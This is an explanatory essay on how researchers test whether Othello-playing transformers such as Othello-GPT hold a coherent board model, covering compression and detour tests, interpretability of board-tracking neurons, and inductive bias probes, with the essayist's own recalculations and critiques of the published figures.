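Two random games rarely reach the same board by different routes after the opening, because the number of possible games grows quickly. Counts of Othello games can be used to estimate how early the test boards occur. *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006) lists how many move sequences exist at each depth (Reversi is the game's older name, and a ply is one move by one player). Of two companion lists, *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply* gives the number of different boards, and *Number of Othello positions with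 unique realization* gives the number that only one sequence reaches. Subtracting the number of single-sequence boards from the number of different boards gives the number that the compression test could use.

| Moves played | Move sequences | Different boards | Boards with more than one move order | Expected in 1,000 random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 244 | 236 | 8 | 8 |
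| 5 | 1,396 | 1,288 | 96 | 28 |
| 6 | 8,200 | 7,092 | 932 | 17 |
| 7 | 55,092 | 42,614 | 9,270 | 5 |
| 8 | 390,216 | 269,352 | 77,972 | 1 |

After three moves, only two boards can be reached by more than one move order. One follows either f5 f6 e6 or e6 f6 f5, and the other, its counterpart on the opposite side of the centre, follows either c4 c3 d3 or d3 c3 c4.

The last column is a rough estimate of how many boards a set of 1,000 random games would reach by at least two different orders. It treats all sequences of the same length as equally likely and assumes that no board has more than three orders. At move 5, for example, the chance that at least one of the games follows a given sequence is

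$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1396}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.51$$

so a board with two possible orders is reached by both about 26% of the time. The total comes to about 60 shared boards, and roughly nine in ten of them occur within the first six moves. If Vafa and colleagues simulated the 1,000 games only once, their 1,000 compression tests drew repeatedly on these few boards, and the small standard errors they report understate the uncertainty.

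The test still covers more than the opening, since the continuations run to the end of the game. It checks whether an early difference in move order affects the model's predictions at any later point. It rarely checks whether a model makes the same predictions after two long and very different games that reach the same board around move 30.

The random-game model could have memorized each five-move opening, since it saw each one about 14,000 times on average in its 20 million training games. But by move 10 there are more than 24 million possible sequences, which exceeds the number of training games. Memorizing whole sequences therefore can't explain why the model's predictions continue to agree for another 50 moves.

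The compression test is partly out of distribution for the championship model, which was trained on tournament games. Vafa and colleagues describe only one way of choosing Othello boards for the test, and it uses random games. Many of the resulting openings contain moves that tournament players avoid. Failure is still informative, because an odd opening should make little difference to a model that had learned to update the board by the rules. But the score doesn't show how the model would treat the transpositions that occur in human play. Running the same test on pairs of move orders from the tournament records could show this.

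### One disagreement is enough to fail

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the compression test very strict. Suppose that a model's predictions after the two move orders agree on a proportion $p$ of the moves checked, and that disagreements are independent. A pair with $N$ checked moves then passes with probability $p^N$. From a board at move 20, thirty continuations of 40 moves make 1,200 checks, and a model with 99.9% agreement would pass only

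$$0.999^{1200} \approx 0.30$$

of the pairs. Most test boards are earlier than that. From move 5, there are about 1,650 checks, and the same model would pass 19% of the pairs.

A published score of 0.00 means that the pass rate was below 0.5%. With 1,650 independent checks, any agreement rate below about 99.7% would produce that score. The score could therefore come from a model whose predictions for the two games are unrelated, or from one whose predictions differ on one move in 200.

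The same arithmetic makes the random-game model's score more impressive. To pass 98% of the pairs, it would need to agree on about 99.999% of the checked moves.

Disagreements are unlikely to be independent. All 30 continuations start from the same board, so the test checks the first few positions many times, and one mistake about the board can affect many later moves. When disagreements cluster, more pairs pass at any given rate of agreement. The random-game model may therefore agree somewhat less often than the calculation suggests, and the championship model's rate may be well below 99.7%. A direct count of disagreements per move would show the actual rates, but Vafa and colleagues report only the share of pairs that pass.

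### Legal moves that experts avoid

The threshold of 0.01 suits the random-game model well. Even in a position with 20 legal moves, an ideal predictor of random games gives each one a probability of 0.05, while illegal moves get close to zero. The threshold is far enough from both values that small changes in the probabilities don't affect which moves exceed it.

For a model of expert play there is no such gap. A legal move that loses a corner for nothing might deserve a probability of one in a thousand, and many playable but unpopular moves will be close to one in a hundred. Suppose the model gives a move 1.1% after one order and 0.9% after the other. The predictions are almost the same, but the test counts the move as accepted in one case and rejected in the other. If it is a possible first move of the continuation, the chance that at least one of the 30 samples includes it is

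$$1 - 0.989^{30} \approx 0.28$$

and that alone would fail the pair.

Still, the low probability of bad moves can't by itself explain the zero score on the compression test. If the model's predictions depended only on the current board and the player to move, they would be identical after both move orders. The model would reject the same bad moves each time and pass the test at any threshold. It can fail only if its predictions also depend on the order of the moves.

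Using move order can help a model predict human games, because the order in which players reach a board may reflect their habits, their strength or the opening they have studied. The compression test would count this as a failure, since it doesn't separate disagreement about which moves are legal from disagreement about which moves a player is likely to make.

The distinction scores have a similar ambiguity. Vafa and colleagues estimate the true boundary from random legal continuations, which often include moves that no expert would play. If the championship model rejects such a move after both sequences, it misses a true difference, and its recall falls. If a move is legal on two boards but good on only one, the model may accept it only on that board, which lowers its precision. So the recall of 0.27 and precision of 0.65 do not directly measure how often the model has the wrong board.

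Vafa and colleagues checked the influence of the threshold by varying it for their models of taxi routes in Manhattan. Lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million raised one model's compression score from 0.10 to 0.70. They report no such check for Othello. A lower threshold would let the championship model accept more of the legal moves that experts avoid, but also more illegal ones, so any improvement in compression would have to be reported with the distinction scores.

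### Games with detours

Vafa and colleagues also ran a detour test, which doesn't use the threshold. The model plays a game by choosing its most probable move each time. With a fixed probability at each turn, the experimenters replace its choice with a different legal move, and the model has to continue from there. The replacement is either a random legal move (a random detour) or the legal move that the model ranks lowest (an adversarial detour). The table shows the percentage of games in which every move was legal.

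| Model and type of detour | No detours | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship model, random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship model, adversarial | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random-game model, random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Random-game model, adversarial | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The test uses only the model's top move, so it doesn't matter whether the model gives other legal moves a probability above or below 0.01. A preference for good moves doesn't explain an illegal top move either, because a model that could identify the legal moves could always choose the one it predicted an expert would be most likely to play, even in a strange position. The championship model's top move in such positions is often illegal.

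A single detour is usually enough to cause a failure. At a detour rate of 1%, a 60-move game has no detours with probability $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. If all of those games finish legally, as the games in the first column do, then games with at least one detour make up the rest of the 66% that finish legally. Only about a quarter of the games with a detour therefore finish legally, or about a third if the detours are adversarial. These fractions are imprecise because the standard errors imply that each table entry rests on about 100 games.

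The perfect score without detours is less impressive than it looks. A model that always plays its top move will repeat the same game from the same start, so the 100% may describe only a handful of different games, all made up of the model's favourite moves. If the championship model made errors independently at its usual rate of 5.17%, the chance of getting through 59 moves without one would be

$$(1 - 0.0517)^{59} \approx 0.04$$

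which is close to the 5% of games that the model finishes with 10% random detours. Its collapse at this rate therefore doesn't require any special weakness in the face of detours. The detours may simply take the model off its favourite line and into positions where it makes its usual number of mistakes.

The model does seem to make more errors per move at higher detour rates. At a rate of 50%, the experimenters choose half of the moves, so the model makes only about 30, yet just 1% of the games finish legally. That corresponds to an error rate of about 14% per move, compared with about 10% at a detour rate of 25% and 5% at a rate of 10%. The figures for the two higher rates are rough because only about one game in a hundred finished legally at each, but the increase is what one would expect if the model relied partly on the patterns of human play.

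The random-game model's ordinary error rate also predicts the outcome. Garg found that the model's top move was legal 99.94% of the time. At that rate, about 97% of 59-move games would be fully legal, in line with the table.

These calculations weaken Vafa and colleagues' claim that the two Othello models score about equally on existing measures and that only the new tests reveal the difference. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the top move was legal 99.99% of the time for the random-game model and 94.83% for the championship model. Over a full game, those rates imply that about 99% of the random-game model's games would stay legal, but only about 4% of the championship model's. The older measure therefore already showed a large gap, which looked small because it was averaged per move.

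The comparison between the models is also uneven. Random detours make a game closely resemble the random-game model's training data, in which every legal move was equally likely, and even an adversarial detour is not unusual for that model. Both kinds of detour take the championship model away from anything it has learned. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the random-game model without any games starting with C5. It still almost never proposed an illegal move on test games that included them, which is better evidence that training on random games produces rules that carry over to unfamiliar games.

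The detour test confirms that the championship model has a fault the threshold can't explain, but it doesn't show where the fault is. The model may represent the wrong board in its activations, or it may represent the right one and fail to turn it into a legal move.

### Scores that measure the size of a disagreement

A graded score would help to separate a slight inconsistency from a complete one. *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (Laufer and Kleinberg, 2025) defines one for rules that a finite automaton can express. A model $(\epsilon, \delta)$-matches an automaton if it meets two conditions. Its behaviour must differ by no more than $\epsilon$ after any two sequences that lead to the same state. After any two sequences that lead to different states, the probabilities it gives to the continuations that the automaton treats differently must diverge by at least $\delta$. Here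 $\epsilon$ is a permitted difference, whereas Vafa and colleagues use the same letter for their acceptance threshold.

Laufer and Kleinberg introduce Myhill-Nerode Divergence to measure the second kind of difference. They test the framework on transformers trained on artificial languages.

For the transposition above, the first condition would count a change from 1.1% to 0.9% as small, and a change from 90% on f4 after one order to 90% on d6 after the other as large. That would answer the objection about all-or-nothing scoring, but only part of the objection about expert play, since both f4 and d6 are legal. To detect a disagreement about the rules, an experimenter would need to compare how much probability the model gives to illegal moves after each order.

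An experimenter who can ask a model directly what is allowed avoids both problems. Vafa and colleagues did this with eight large language models and a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far, and a further statement is valid if it is true in at least one of them. The models were given two different lists of statements that led to the same state and had to judge, after each list, whether further statements were valid.

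GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats, but its judgements were consistent for only 21% of the states tested. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest score, 53%. A disagreement may reflect an error in the model's written reasoning, but it can't reflect a preference for one valid statement over another, because the model is asked whether each statement is valid. Vafa and colleagues also checked only five statements per state. This version of the test can't be used on Othello-GPT, which outputs only moves.

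A more ambitious test reconstructs the automaton that a model's output implies and compares it with the true one. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* extends Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, which learns an automaton from answers about whether particular sequences belong to a language. Here a language model supplies those answers and also generates valid sequences from a given beginning. In experiments on 11 simple formal languages, the method recovered automata from transformers and used them to find sequences that the transformers got wrong.

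The same method could not produce a complete automaton for Othello. A learned automaton needs a separate state for every board that allows different continuations, and the game has about 3.8 billion different boards after 13 moves alone, according to Brobecker's list. The method might work for a restricted version of the game, such as a smaller board or the last few moves. For the full game, testing individual pairs remains the practical choice, and the results depend on how the experimenter chooses the pairs.

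## The local rules from which the model builds its board

The random-game model has an accurate board in its activations, and its predictions hardly depend on move order. Neither result explains how the model gets from a list of moves to a board. An ordinary program replays the game, computing each board from the previous one:

$$B_n = f(B_{n-1}, m_n)$$

Here $m_n$ is the $n$th move, and $f$ places the disc and makes the flips. An eight-layer transformer can't apply $f$ move by move through a whole game. Attention in any layer can use only what the layers below have computed for earlier moves. If the finished board after move $n-1$ first appears in one layer's output, the next layer is the earliest that can use it to compute the board after move $n$. At one update per layer, the model would run out of layers after about eight moves. Nanda and colleagues note that a full replay would need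 as many layers as the longest game has moves.

The model must therefore use some kind of shortcut. A team that began reverse-engineering it in 2024 concluded in an interim report that it probably combines many independent rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that the model also learns a single compact algorithm. Later evidence for their account is stronger for the rules that find legal moves on a board than for those that build the board.

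### Occupied squares and copied colours

The studies of these rules number the eight layers from 0 to 7, and so does the rest of this section.

The model works out which squares are occupied in a single step, since the attention heads in layer 0 only need to pass on which moves players have made. Nanda and colleagues compared the vectors that these heads add for each move with the probe's direction for "empty" on the same square. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. The probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before this attention step and 98.9% immediately after it.

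Colour is harder, but the model can copy part of the answer from earlier moves. For a given disc, let $r_n = 1$ if it belongs to the player to move after move $n$ and $r_n = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. If the disc does not flip between moves $k$ and $n$, and nobody passes, then

$$r_n = (-1)^{n-k}\, r_k$$

A head can copy the label unchanged if it attends only to moves an even number of steps back, or reverse it if it attends to moves an odd number of steps back. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all the heads in layers 2 and 3 of their own eight-layer model attended to only one player's moves.

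*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces this copying in a smaller Othello model with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. The method splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one game, a feature in layer 2 encoded the colours of several neighbouring squares after move 8. Its three largest inputs came from moves 6, 7 and 8. One head supplied the information from moves 6 and 8, which the same player had made, and another supplied that from move 7 with the owners reversed, as the formula requires.

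This case study covers a single position. The three inputs made up only a small part of the feature's activation, although most of the other inputs carried much the same information. The study shows that a transformer can copy colours in this way, but it doesn't show how much of the board the random-game model gets by copying.

### A rule for one corner of the board

Copying fails whenever a disc flips. The smaller model detected one such flip by combining three features in layer 0, one for each of three discs the players had just placed in a line. The MLP in layer 1 acted as a logical "and", marking the middle disc as flipped when the outer two belonged to one player and the middle one to the other.

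The 2024 team worked out a similar rule in the random-game model. One neuron in layer 1 becomes active when a player has just moved to a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied. It then pushes the model's board towards "theirs" on b4, c4 and d4. Suppose Black plays a4 when White has discs on b4 and c4 and Black has one on d4. The white discs flip, so all three squares now hold black discs. White moves next, and for White these discs are "theirs", so the rule labels them correctly.

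The check on b4 involves a second neuron, in layer 0, which suppresses the first. Three attention heads carry information about whether b4 appears earlier in the game. If it does, they keep the second neuron inactive, so the first can respond.

The rule does not depend on the colours of the discs on b4 and c4. Black's move to a4 might be legal only because it flips discs on a diagonal, while b4, c4 and d4 hold white discs with no black disc beyond them. Nothing in the row flips, but the neuron still pushes the model's labels for all three squares towards the wrong owner. The team found that when the rule misfired, the model still reached the correct labels for b4 and c4, but in later layers than usual. The rule also applies only to this part of the board, so other neurons must handle the same arrangement elsewhere.

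Corrections of this kind may explain why, when the team applied a linear probe after each layer, the probability for a square's owner repeatedly rose and fell through layers 0 to 4, before the board mostly settled around layer 5. One would expect this if many fallible rules add their contributions separately. However, the team had trained the probe only on activations from layer 6, and probes fitted to the earlier layers might show a steadier progression. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and found that average accuracy rose steadily until layer 6. The two results are compatible, since individual squares can fluctuate while the average improves.

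The model also represents flips. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.75 after layer 0 to 0.97 after layer 5. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs and compared the model's moves with those legal on a board where that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model uses this information too. Replaying the game would also involve computing the flips at each move, but the model has too few layers to do this one move after another.

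### Neurons that detect legal moves

Once the board is available, legal moves can be found by checking local patterns. Each of the 60 playable squares has between 15 and 18 patterns, one for each direction and length of the line of discs that a move there could enclose, for a total of 960.

The 2024 team found neurons that respond almost exactly to groups of these patterns. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75% of the patterns at an F1 score above 0.99. The true coverage may be slightly higher, because the team's total of 1,036 patterns equals the count for all 64 squares, including the four central ones where nobody can play.

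Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Two of them had also worked on the 2024 study, so this is not an independent replication. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the content of any square, the latest move or the discs that move flipped. They then turned each path to a high predicted activation into a list of conditions joined by "and", and joined these lists with "or".

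The trees, fitted on 6,000 games, explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, or about 45%. The other neurons may take part in computations spread over many neurons, or follow rules that take more than four questions to express.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the trees capture what the neurons contribute by replacing the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activations, sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6.

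A second experiment tested individual rules. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value, averaged over the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area.

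| Remaining probability | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% of original | 7.7 | 0.76 |
| Below 5% of original | 23.9 | 4.0 |
| Below 10% of original | 34.4 | 7.9 |

The damage is much greater for the targeted pattern, so the trees identify something specific about what these neurons do. But the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the targeted cases, so other neurons must also support it, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

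These results reveal less about how the model builds its board. The trees receive the correct board and the latest flips as inputs, so a tree can match a neuron to the rule "e5 has just flipped" without showing how the model computed that flip. The neurons that fit simple rules are also concentrated in layers 5 and 6, while the model builds the board mainly in earlier layers. Singh and colleagues suggest that those earlier layers use a more distributed computation. They also cite circuits that Jim Maar described in 2025, which carry changes of ownership across moves. Their method doesn't capture these circuits because the circuits don't follow single-neuron rules.

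The model seems to store the state of each square in a single set of directions, however it computes that state. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a linear probe used for each square after layer 5, then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the level of random guessing among three options. Rules for different parts of the board can therefore contribute to a shared representation, which the later layers use to find legal moves.

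### Where the rules may have gaps

A collection of local rules can be right for almost all positions in ordinary games and still fail on an arrangement that no rule covers, or where several rules go wrong together. The rules also have to produce the same board when different move orders lead to the same position. In the opening f5 f6 e6, the last move flips e5 along its column, between e4 and e6. In e6 f6 f5, which reaches the same position, the last move flips e5 along its row, between d5 and f5. A program that replays the game uses the same procedure for both, but a model with separate rules for rows and columns needs both rules to work. If one were missing, the model could represent two different boards for the same position.

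The random-game model's compression score of 0.98 suggests that such failures are rare for the openings that produce most of the test boards. The score is less informative about later gaps, because if the model mishandles a move played 20 turns after the two move orders reach the same board, it may make the same mistake in both games, and the compression test would count that as agreement.

The clearest measured gap comes directly after a pass, when illegal top moves were more than 20 times as common as they were overall in Garg's tests. Copying colours by counting moves would produce this kind of problem, because an unmarked pass changes whose turn it is without adding a move, and the formula above then assigns every copied disc to the wrong player. The model still almost always chooses a legal move in these positions, so it must usually detect the pass somehow. Passes are also more common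 late in the game, which may account for part of the difference.

Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in board accuracy late in the game, when in some positions no layer has a fully correct board. The model may not compute the full board because simpler rules are enough to find legal moves, or it may have learned those rules because it has difficulty computing the board. The errors are evidence of a limit on what the model can compute only if the second explanation is right.

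To measure how often the model makes errors over whole games, Cao and colleagues had it play 1,000 games against itself, sampling each move from its own probabilities. In 885 of the games every move was legal, which corresponds to an average of about 0.2% illegal choices per move. According to their appendix, their figure of 7.1% at move 58 is the accumulated probability of an illegal move up to that point in a game, rather than the error rate at that move alone, so it would rise even if the model were equally reliable at every stage.

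These measurements show where the model is less reliable, but none of them ties an illegal move to a particular missing or faulty rule. The link to local rules is therefore still an inference.

### Can a collection of rules be an algorithm?

The case for calling the computation a "bag of heuristics" rests on rules like the one for a4, which is approximate, applies to one place and depends on other rules to correct it. One reply is that any fast parallel computation may look like this from the inside. Adding two binary numbers is an example. At school we add from right to left and carry as we go, which takes one step per digit. A circuit can instead work out every carry at once. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the digits in position $j$, the carry into position $i$ is

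$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\left(a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k \vee b_k)\right)$$

A position receives a carry if both digits are 1 in some earlier position and every position in between has at least one 1 to pass the carry along. Someone examining the circuit one component at a time would find only small, separate checks, but together they add without error. They form an algorithm because one short formula generates them all and covers every case.

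By this standard, the rules for legal moves are a good candidate. The 960 patterns come from one short description, and a network that detected all of them correctly would apply the rules of Othello exactly. Even with a general method, the network would have to repeat the check for every square, so using different neurons for different squares does not show that it lacks one.

The rules for building the board are harder to defend in this way, since the known example gives wrong answers in some positions. But they may be close to the best that a network of this depth and width can do. The model can't use finished earlier boards to compute the current one, so it has to work with partial results. A guess that is usually right can be useful if later layers correct it when it is wrong. The eight-layer model of Hazineh and colleagues proposed an illegal move 0.1% of the time, far less often than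 their one-layer models. This fits the idea that extra layers help with corrections, but the larger model also had many more parameters.

The random-game model may have separate rules because its 25 million parameters give it room to store many special cases that a smaller network would have to replace with something more general. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to map the rules in layers 0 to 4 as thoroughly as Singh and colleagues mapped those in layers 5 and 6. They could then check whether similar rules exist for every line on the board, and whether the model's wrong boards occur where a rule is missing.

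## Othello models fine-tuned on new tasks: wrong boards, right legal moves

Getting a square wrong doesn't hurt a model's next-move predictions if the same moves would be legal either way. For example, the boards after the openings f5 and e6 differ on two squares, but White has the same three replies to both: d6, f4 and f6. In 2025, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan tested whether Othello models treat such boards as interchangeable. Three of the four had also worked on the compression test, which examines the output of a finished model. The newer test, the inductive bias probe, trains the model further on an unfamiliar task and examines how it generalises. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the examples fit many. Although the test is called a probe, it doesn't read the model's activations.

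### Random labels for boards

The 2025 team gives every board a random label, 0 or 1, so two sequences that reach the same board always share a label. They fine-tune a pretrained model's parameters on 100 labelled sequences and record its guesses for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time. Because the label of a new board is unpredictable, they check only which guesses agree, not whether they are right.

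Write $\phi(x)$ for the board after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the model's guess after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores, averaged over datasets and pairs of sequences, are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big]$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different states. The random labels of two different boards agree half the time, so even a perfect model has a D-IB of only 1/2 under this formula. The team therefore rescales both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The calculations below assume the simplest rescaling, $2\,\text{R-IB} - 1$ and $2\,\text{D-IB}$.

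Four short openings show why the test needs both scores. The sequences f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5 reach one board, and c4 c3 d3 and d3 c3 c4 reach another. A hypothetical model trains on the first sequence of each pair and then predicts the labels of all four. The table averages the results over the four ways of labelling the two boards.

| How the model guesses | Same-board pairs that agree | Different-board pairs that agree | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
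|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the board | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remembers the two training sequences, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/4 |

### Pretraining lowers the transformer's score

The team tested a transformer, an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and keep a running summary of the moves so far. Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, a newer design that also keeps a summary. The team pretrained each network to predict Othello moves, then fine-tuned it and compared it with a copy that had the same fine-tuning but no pretraining.

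| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

None of the pretrained networks comes close to 1 on both scores. The pretrained transformer's scores correspond to guesses that agree for 85% of same-board pairs and 69% of different-board pairs. For the untrained transformer, the rates are 85% and 58%. Learning to play Othello therefore made the transformer worse at telling boards apart on the new task. It helped the RNN, the LSTM and Mamba by widening the gap between the two rates, and made little difference to Mamba-2.

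The choice of sequences may explain why an untrained network, which should not know anything about Othello boards, scored well. The team used 210 ten-move openings that reordered the same ten squares, so that a network could not tell the final boards apart by which squares were occupied. But they also included every shorter beginning of these openings, for a total of 2,100 sequences. The beginnings contain different sets of moves, so a network can tell many of their boards apart without working out any flips. Many of the shortest must also be exact duplicates, since only four first moves are legal, and any network gives identical guesses for identical inputs. Scoring only distinct sequences that occupy the same squares would show more about whether a network works out flips.

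The results for larger fine-tuning sets are harder to explain away. As the number of labelled examples rose from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's D-IB increased from 0.363 to 0.853, but its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. With more examples, the transformer relied more on differences between sequences that lead to the same board, whereas a network that generalised by the board would keep its predictions for such sequences consistent however many examples it was trained on.

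### Tasks that depend on the whole board

The team also fine-tuned the networks on three more natural questions about a position: whether the board has more black or white discs (majority), whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half (board balance), and whether Black has more discs than White along the edges (edge balance). The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with pretraining.

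| Network | Majority | Board balance | Edge balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 75.4 → 95.6 | 85.5 → 96.5 | 96.7 → 99.6 |
| RNN | 75.5 → 79.2 | 80.6 → 85.6 | 81.6 → 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6 → 90.1 | 86.4 → 92.7 | 95.3 → 98.2 |
| Mamba | 81.6 → 93.7 | 88.8 → 93.1 | 95.2 → 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 → 97.0 | 89.1 → 97.6 | 96.9 → 99.5 |

Pretraining helped every network on every task, and it helped the transformer a great deal, even though it had lowered that network's D-IB. The transformer could reuse much of what it learned from predicting moves to answer questions about the board. But these tasks tolerate mistakes, since a count of discs usually gives the right majority even if a few squares are wrong.

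The team concludes that networks with better inductive bias scores transfer better, citing correlations of up to 0.97 between the transfer results and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but it reports these correlations without their signs. For edge-balance accuracy, the correlation recomputed from the published scores of all ten networks is −0.96, so networks with higher ratios did worse. This correlation comes mostly from the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, while the others lie between 1 and 5. Without that network, the correlation is about −0.4. The transfer tasks therefore don't support the claim that the inductive bias scores predict how well a network reuses the board.

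### Wrong boards and groups of boards

In another experiment, the team fine-tuned a pretrained network to output the content of every square. The predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. For example, a network that output the board for the opening e6 when Black had played f5 would get two squares wrong but all three of White's legal replies right. The team interprets the result as a sign that the network recovers only enough of the board to work out the next legal moves.

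This result comes from Mamba models pretrained on one million games, so it doesn't carry over directly to the random-game model. Many squares have no effect on the current legal moves, so a network whose errors fell on random squares would also sometimes get the moves right. To show that the errors fall mainly on squares that don't affect the legal moves, one would have to compare them with the same number of errors placed at random.

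The team then returned to the random labels to test the idea of grouping. Let $q(x)$ be the set of legal next moves after sequence $x$. They split the pairs of sequences with different boards into those with the same set of moves and those with different sets, and computed D-IB for each:

$$\text{D-IB}_{=} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j),\ q(x_i) = q(x_j)\big]$$

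$$\text{D-IB}_{\neq} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j),\ q(x_i) \neq q(x_j)\big]$$

The pair of openings f5 and e6 counts towards the first score because both leave White with the same legal replies. The pair f5 and c4 counts towards the second because White has different replies to c4 (c3, c5 and e3). If a network generalises by legal moves, it should confuse f5 with e6 more often than with c4, much as a navigation model might confuse two street intersections with the same exits.

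All five networks scored lower on the first kind of pair. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind and 0.625 on the second. The LSTM had the smallest gap, with 0.519 and 0.610. This fits the grouping hypothesis, but boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways. A network that generalised by overall resemblance would also show a gap, and the team did not control for how many squares differed between the boards in each pair.

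Grouping also explains very little of the transformer's low D-IB. The transformer's overall score of 0.624 is almost the same as its score for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can make up at most about 1% of all pairs. Even when the legal moves differ, the pretrained transformer confuses boards more often than its untrained copy does overall.

### Why a model learns squares that do not matter yet

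Evidence from a transformer's activations supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports training a six-layer transformer on about five million random games. The paper calls a disc useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves. A disc is useless if, for instance, every square in its row, column and diagonals is full, because no move can then be made on a line with it. Linear probes recovered useful discs better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

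To explain the gap, Rofin and colleagues traced where the training signal comes from. Training changes the parameters according to the gradient of the loss $L$, the total prediction error. For the activation vector at a given move and layer, they split this gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the prediction of the next move. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which can depend on this vector through attention. The shared part comes from computations that bypass the vector but use the same parameters, which a transformer applies at every position.

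They trained the model once to obtain the probes, then repeated the identical run and measured how far each part moved the probes' readings towards their final values. The direct part helped the model represent useful discs, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 12.4 on their scale. For useless discs, its effect was indistinguishable from zero (−4.7 to 2.7), but the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) helped. The model learns to represent discs that don't matter now, though less reliably, because they may matter several moves later. The measurements come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

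This result is compatible with the high probe accuracy of the random-game model, because a model can represent nearly every square correctly and make most of its few errors on squares that don't affect the next move.

### Learning a new task and playing the old one

The inductive bias probe measures how a network learns, while the compression test measures what a fixed network predicts, so good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other. The board may be easy to decode from a transformer's activations, but the same activations carry information about the order of the moves. With only 100 random labels to fit, fine-tuning can use either. A low R-IB shows that fine-tuning did not rely on the board alone, but it does not show that the original model did not represent the board.

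The transformer's design helps explain this gap between learning and playing. A transformer can use the whole list of moves each time it predicts a new one. It could represent the boards after f5 and e6 identically while predicting White's reply, then use the list to separate them when it predicts Black's next move. A recurrent network has only its running summary of the game, so if it merged the two boards in that summary, it could not tell them apart later.

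The workshop abstract *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* proposes that researchers who deny that a model has a robust world model should either examine the model's internals or argue that their behavioural test brings out everything the model can do. The random-label test does not meet this standard, because the same transformer answered the majority question correctly 95.6% of the time after a different kind of fine-tuning.

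Another possible objection, that the networks were poor Othello players, applies to an earlier version of the study, in which they trained on 7.7 million moves and the transformer's top move was legal only 91.5% of the time. The scores above come from a revised version with 20 million training games and about 3.8 million held-out games, the same sizes as the random-game set of Li and colleagues. The revised table of legal moves lists 99.9% for the transformer, although the accompanying text still reports about 90%. The table's figure is close to the 99.99% that Li and colleagues measured for the random-game model.

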